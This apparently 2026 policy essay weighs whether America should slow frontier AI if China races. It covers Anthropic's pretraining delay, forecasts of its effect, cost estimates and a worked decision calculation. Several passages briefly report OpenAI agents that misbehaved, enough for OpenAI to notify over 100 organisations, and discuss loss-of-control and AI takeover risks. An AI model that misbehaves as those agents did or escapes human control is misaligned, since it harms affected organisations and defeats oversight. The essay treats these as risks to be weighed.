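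Anthropic did keep its one firm promise. By late November, it had begun working with embedded evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. He still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building stronger models to work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

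### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that Anthropic was delaying a training run without stopping its research. While the run waits, researchers can keep improving their methods and testing them on smaller models. They can then use those improvements in the delayed run and make up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the group's model suggests.

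Anthropic also announced an experiment that may matter more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research into stronger AI. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI).

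| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| A 14-day wait after every new frontier model | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| A 60- to 90-day wait after every such model | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 months later, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later with a 60-day wait |

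The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. The forecasts for the waiting periods also assume that companies will keep to them as AI development accelerates, which nobody has promised. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might buy an extra year or two, but nothing in the table comes close to that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's plan to braking from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near a cliff. After reading the new essay, he decided that 85 would have been a better figure than 50.

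In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since Anthropic may lose its lead over a rival in six weeks without much changing when dangerous AI arrives. The risk to Anthropic's lead is evidence that it means what it says, while the two to three days measure the time the world gains. Any improvement in security or alignment would be a separate benefit. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected much harm.

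### What publication is good for

Publication still has value. Outsiders know that Anthropic weakened its policy because both versions are public, so the Future of Life Institute could ask the company to reverse the change. Outsiders couldn't detect a similar change at DeepSeek, which never published a policy. Anthropic now also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, so critics can later check which ones it has met.

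The Hugging Face attack shows how disclosure can help outsiders check a company. OpenAI published its own technical report and let METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, publish a separate 91-page analysis. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The agents' message board was about two months old by then, so the outside analysis covered only part of what happened. Even so, the two reports contain facts that a company interested only in its image would have preferred to leave out.

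Amodei compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf objected that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. Without the threat of such penalties, evaluators at an AI lab can report a broken promise but cannot make the company keep it.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that publish the most, also have the strongest safeguards in outside tests. This is the best evidence that labs that say more also take more care, though publishing may not be the cause. Both companies are rich, keep their weights private and sell to large businesses that would punish a scandal, and these conditions would encourage better safeguards regardless of what the companies published.

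The American labs' record suggests that what a lab publishes is a fair guide to how well it protects its released models from misuse, but a poor guide to whether it will slow down when a competitor is close. The Chinese labs' silence is therefore some evidence for step 2, the claim that they do little about catastrophic risk. It is much weaker evidence for step 4, the claim that China will not slow down, because American labs that published a great deal barely slowed down.

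### The same suspicion in China

Many Chinese commentators distrust American labs because of the labs' public statements. In June 2026, Anthropic published a report warning that AI might soon improve itself without human help and calling on the major labs to slow or pause frontier research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a share sale days earlier.

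After the September essay, the state newspaper Global Times published a longer criticism, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), which attributed the calls to a desire to maintain market dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the leaders wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for other firms. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could absorb the cost of audits and safety tests while newcomers would struggle. The paper also argued that a company that believed in slowing down would act accordingly, and listed Anthropic's deals for computing power, including more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon and about $1.25 billion a month with Musk's SpaceX.

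This demand to judge labs by their actions is fair. Some Americans, including David Sacks, suspect the same motive. But Global Times has its own interest in discrediting an essay that supported keeping chip controls on China.

American critics take Chinese labs' silence about safety as a sign of carelessness, while Chinese critics attribute American labs' talk of danger to greed. Both explanations are hard to refute because a suspicious critic could also find fault with the opposite behaviour. If DeepSeek published a safety framework, an American could call it propaganda, and if Anthropic stopped talking about danger, a Chinese commentator could call it reckless. Motives can also be mixed, as Amodei may sincerely fear AI and also see that rules would help his company.

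Better evidence would come from cases in which sincerity and self-interest lead to different actions. The January start date for training is one such case. If Anthropic's security is not ready by then and a rival has just released a stronger model, a company that only wanted good publicity would begin training anyway. Another case is the waiting period in the rules Anthropic supports. It would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would restrain the leading labs before newcomers. That counts against the charge of protecting incumbents, but Amodei's support for keeping the chip controls fits the Chinese reading.

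For the Chinese labs, the corresponding evidence is what they do when nobody is making them act and acting would mean giving up a lot. A careful but silent lab should have internal records of dangerous-capability tests from before its releases, and should sometimes delay a model because of them. A careless lab would have no such records, or records of bad results that changed nothing. Evaluators with an employee's access could tell the difference at Moonshot or DeepSeek as well as at Anthropic, even if the companies published nothing.

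## If China will not slow down, does it follow that America must not?

Suppose evaluators gained access to DeepSeek and Moonshot and found no records of dangerous-capability tests and no delayed releases. Suppose also that the Chinese government intended to press on regardless. Steps 1 to 4 of the argument would then hold, but step 5, that the United States must not slow down or regulate, would still need more support. It depends on how much danger American precautions would remove and how much of the American lead they would use up.

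### The case for racing

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the fullest recent case for staying ahead. Anthropic put American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and argued that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Without these measures, it said, Chinese labs might catch up with American labs or even overtake them by 2028.

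The military stakes are large. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and a government could field a new capability within weeks. Anthropic's main example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners in April, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used the head start to break into American infrastructure. The stakes are also political, because repressive governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and AI could do that work instead.

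Unlike Bessent and Johnson, Anthropic also cites the labs' silence. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites evidence of weak safeguards in released models. If Chinese developers are careless, a Chinese lead would raise the risk of catastrophe for everyone. Anthropic competes with these labs and would profit if they had fewer chips, but government testers also found the safeguards weak.

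A lead can also give a country time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that every month of lead would matter for safety, because in a tight race both sides would feel forced to abandon caution. This is a good argument for having a lead, but it counts against step 5, because a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it for precautions. A country that never slows down for fear of shrinking its lead gets none of this benefit. Anthropic's chief executive doesn't accept step 5. In November, Amodei rejected a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but in the same essay he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

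In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he found more assertion than evidence that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. He asked how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. His questions are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of Chinese domination, but a danger doesn't have to be certain to justify some effort to avoid it.

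### An uncontrolled system is dangerous wherever it is built

The case for racing assumes that whoever builds the most capable AI will control it. If people lose control of the system, it hardly matters which country built it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state can race towards superintelligence, which is assumed to carry a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause for maximum safety. Loss of control harms both states, whichever one causes it, and the harm can exceed the benefit of winning.

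In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they are nearly level and fear defeat more. Sometimes each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. Under other conditions, the frontrunner does best to pause even while the laggard races, because the frontrunner is likely to win anyway and fears catastrophe more than defeat. Step 5 is then false even though step 4 is true. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, and two of the seven work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence. The model therefore shows only that step 5 can be false under some conditions, which may not hold today.

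Goldstein and Salib (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, published by the Institute for Law and AI. They were responding to Americans who took DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that the United States had lost its lead and must race harder. They compared the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner with half a mile left should run if the rival has ten miles left, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. So if R1 had brought China level, both countries had more reason to cooperate.

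Goldstein and Salib also considered races with "momentum", in which each further step ahead is worth more than the last. AI could work like this if it speeds up its own development. A country already ahead then has good reason to race harder, while two evenly matched countries gain little because each can match the other's investment. As an alternative to racing, they proposed a joint frontier lab with one American and one Chinese chief executive, in which the two countries would share profit and control equally. Neither country would then get the most powerful systems first or be tempted to attack first.

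This argument weakens step 5 less than it seems to, because it needs a rival who is willing to cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib accept that if winning and losing are the only options, a runner should "run like mad". Granting step 4 leaves only those two options. The United States is also several months ahead, so the momentum version gives it a reason to race. But the footrace analogy leaves out loss of control. If running too fast could kill both runners, even the leader would have a reason to slow down.

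A careless rival is also a reason for more defensive work. If a Chinese lab releases a model that helps criminals write malware, American labs can't undo the damage by training a stronger model sooner. Someone has to fix vulnerable software before the criminals attack it. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best tools for this. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, so even with equally good models, the United States could run several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. This kind of defence requires strong models, which is a reason not to fall far behind. Those models still need safety tests, since a defender that attackers can hijack is of little use.

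### What precautions cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the safety laws Americans were debating in 2025, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Such laws would make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if the models could.

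Alexander started with METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests on public models, and put their budgets at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth to that. People at AI labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If America could train a model ten times as large as China's best, these rules would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

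Chip policy matters far more on this measure. Alexander cited projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Allowing sales of advanced chips to China could reduce that to about twice as much. He also thought that safety rules might increase the American lead, because SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and location checks would make chip smuggling harder.

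The estimate leaves out the cost of dealing with any danger the tests find. A company that learns its model can help build a weapon has to retrain, restrict or withhold it, which could cost far more than $25 million. The fraction also depends on Alexander's guess about GPT-6, and the same tests would add 1 percent to the cost of a $2.5 billion training run. People also usually measure the American lead in months. A one-month delay would use up a quarter of a four-month lead, or a ninth of a nine-month lead, unless the company continued its research during the delay, as it normally would.

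Skipping precautions can also slow a lab down. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and that the company had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. If a steadier pace had prevented some of these problems, it might not have slowed OpenAI overall.

### A worked decision

A calculation with invented numbers shows the tradeoff America faces in taking precautions if China races whatever America does. Suppose that racing carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and, if there is no catastrophe, a 10 percent chance that America loses its lead. Precautions cut the chance of catastrophe to 15 percent but raise the chance of losing the lead to *q*. An American lead is worth 100, a Chinese lead 40 and a catastrophe 0.

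Racing is then worth 0.80 × (0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 40), which is 75.2.

Precautions are worth 0.85 × ((1 − *q*) × 100 + *q* × 40), which is 85 − 51*q*.

Precautions are better as long as *q* is below about 19 percent, so America should accept them even if they nearly double its chance of losing the lead. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Precautions are better if *q* is below |
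|---|---|
| No change | 19% |
| A Chinese lead is as bad as a catastrophe (worth 0) | 15% |
| A Chinese lead is fairly tolerable (worth 70) | 29% |
| Precautions cut the risk of catastrophe only to 19% | 12% |
| Precautions cut the risk of catastrophe to 10% | 27% |
| Racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and precautions cut it to 4% | 12% |

Racing is the better choice when precautions hardly work, when the danger was small to begin with, or when precautions use up much of the lead. Fear of China affects this choice less than one might expect. Even someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be as bad as a catastrophe should accept precautions that raise the chance of losing the lead from 10 percent to 15 percent.

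Chinese carelessness weakens the case for American precautions in one way, because those precautions make only American systems safer. Suppose 12 of the 20 percentage points of risk come from Chinese systems, and American precautions remove a quarter of the other 8. The total risk then falls only from 20 percent to 18, and the limit on *q* drops from 19 percent to about 14.

People who expect much greater danger reach a very different answer. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration in which the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent if development goes at full speed, and around 40 percent under strict regulation that still keeps America ahead. With those risks and the values used here, precautions would be slightly better than racing even if they made a Chinese lead certain.

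### Light rules and a full pause

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025 by saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style regulations. Whether a rule would help China win depends on the rule. In the worked example, light rules on testing and disclosure that raise the chance of losing the lead from 10 to 10.5 percent are worth having if they cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 19.7 percent. A long American pause that raised the chance of losing the lead to 40 percent would have to cut the risk of catastrophe to about 1 percent to be worthwhile, and it could hardly do that while China kept racing.

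Pacing falls between these two. One proposal, from Lifland and colleagues, would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap on the computing power used to make models more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more lasting. The value of a delay depends on what researchers can learn during it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to study for dangerous behaviour, whereas current models give researchers plenty to study.

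The United States may be able to slow down somewhat without losing its lead. Lifland and colleagues put that lead at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese labs distil American models and use American methods. *America First* suggests that an American slowdown might therefore slow both countries, though its author calls this speculation. Mahmood, who told Congress that distillation keeps Chinese models a few months behind, has less reason than most to expect them to overtake American models if America slows down.

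Chinese spies could wipe out America's lead overnight by stealing the weights of the best American model, and Parrack argues that pacing would give labs time to improve their security. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, enough to do research roughly 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models. With that advantage, the United States could give up some of its lead and still keep up. He also considers the risks that export controls might fail, that China might pool its chips while American companies could not, and that America might lose its lead by accident.

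America could lose its lead by accident if it didn't know how good Chinese models were. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Chinese labs' silence on safety doesn't hide what their models can do, since anyone can test an open-weight model. But Anthropic reported in May that Chinese labs seemed to be starting to keep their best models private. If that continues, American officials will find it harder to tell when they need to speed up again.

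There is also a limit to how much America can slow down alone. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead would last, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and to resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail. China's attitude therefore matters a great deal for a slowdown that lasts years, though it matters little for a law on testing.

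### How the forecast can make itself true

American officials who are sure that China will race may make that more likely. If they drop precautions because they think Chinese labs are careless, Chinese officials have less reason to hold their own labs back. Americans can then point to the lack of Chinese restraint as proof that they were right about China.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, explains that leaders who know nothing about the other country's testing or guardrails will assume it is sacrificing safety to win. Chinese labs' silence could therefore make American policy more reckless even if the labs are careful in private. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race in turn encourages secrecy, and that it could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seems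 unacceptable.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Their choices depended on what the opponent had done before, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. People playing a game are a poor guide to how governments behave, but the result raises a problem for Anthropic's claim that safety talks with China would go best if America had a large lead. If falling behind makes competitors take more risks, a larger American lead could make Chinese labs less careful.

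The mechanism works only if Beijing's decisions respond to Washington's. Alexander thinks American safety measures might strengthen Chinese supporters of caution, but nobody has shown that they would. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think Beijing's position may change as Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. So China could slow down or keep racing for reasons that have little to do with American restraint.

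### AI safety in parallel

To deal with the missing information, Sheehan proposes an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does. The two governments would share warnings about new threats and some methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or escaping human control. China could also share its experience of registering and testing models. Binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary.

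Sharing a test can help a rival build the ability it measures, so Sheehan would choose carefully what to share. If a technique made models 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. Where technical details were too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

The Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but none of this requires them to. Sheehan argues that over the course of a dialogue, it often becomes obvious whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on guardrails. This makes conversation better evidence than silence, because staff at a careless lab would struggle to explain how they designed a safety test if they had never run one.

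Understanding a risk still doesn't guarantee action. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a gap in both the American and Chinese governments between the people who know how to test models and those with the authority to act on the results. A Chinese scientist might answer questions about risk very well and still have no influence over the next model release. An earlier official dialogue on AI, which began in Geneva in 2024, relied on generalist diplomats and security officials and did not continue under the next American president.

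Unofficial talks can address some of the same issues. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe a trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April to discuss loss of control with researchers, officials and people from industry. They concluded that there was a basis for structured talks, and insisted that common cause on shared risks "is not a concession". The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the official dialogue to go further, with preparations for verification and joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. Leicht and Singer caution that the science of verification is still young.

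China could also use the talks to offer more safety work in return for looser chip controls. Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away if that is all Chinese officials want, because a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. Keeping safety separate from chip controls may be difficult because, according to Asia Society, the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations led by Bessent, who also has an important role in managing it. Americans have linked the subjects too, as Amodei did in his September essay. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also attacked the essay. Officials can compare tests for dangerous abilities without discussing chips, but they could hardly negotiate a mutual slowdown without doing so, because the number of chips each country holds would determine how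 fast it could start racing again.
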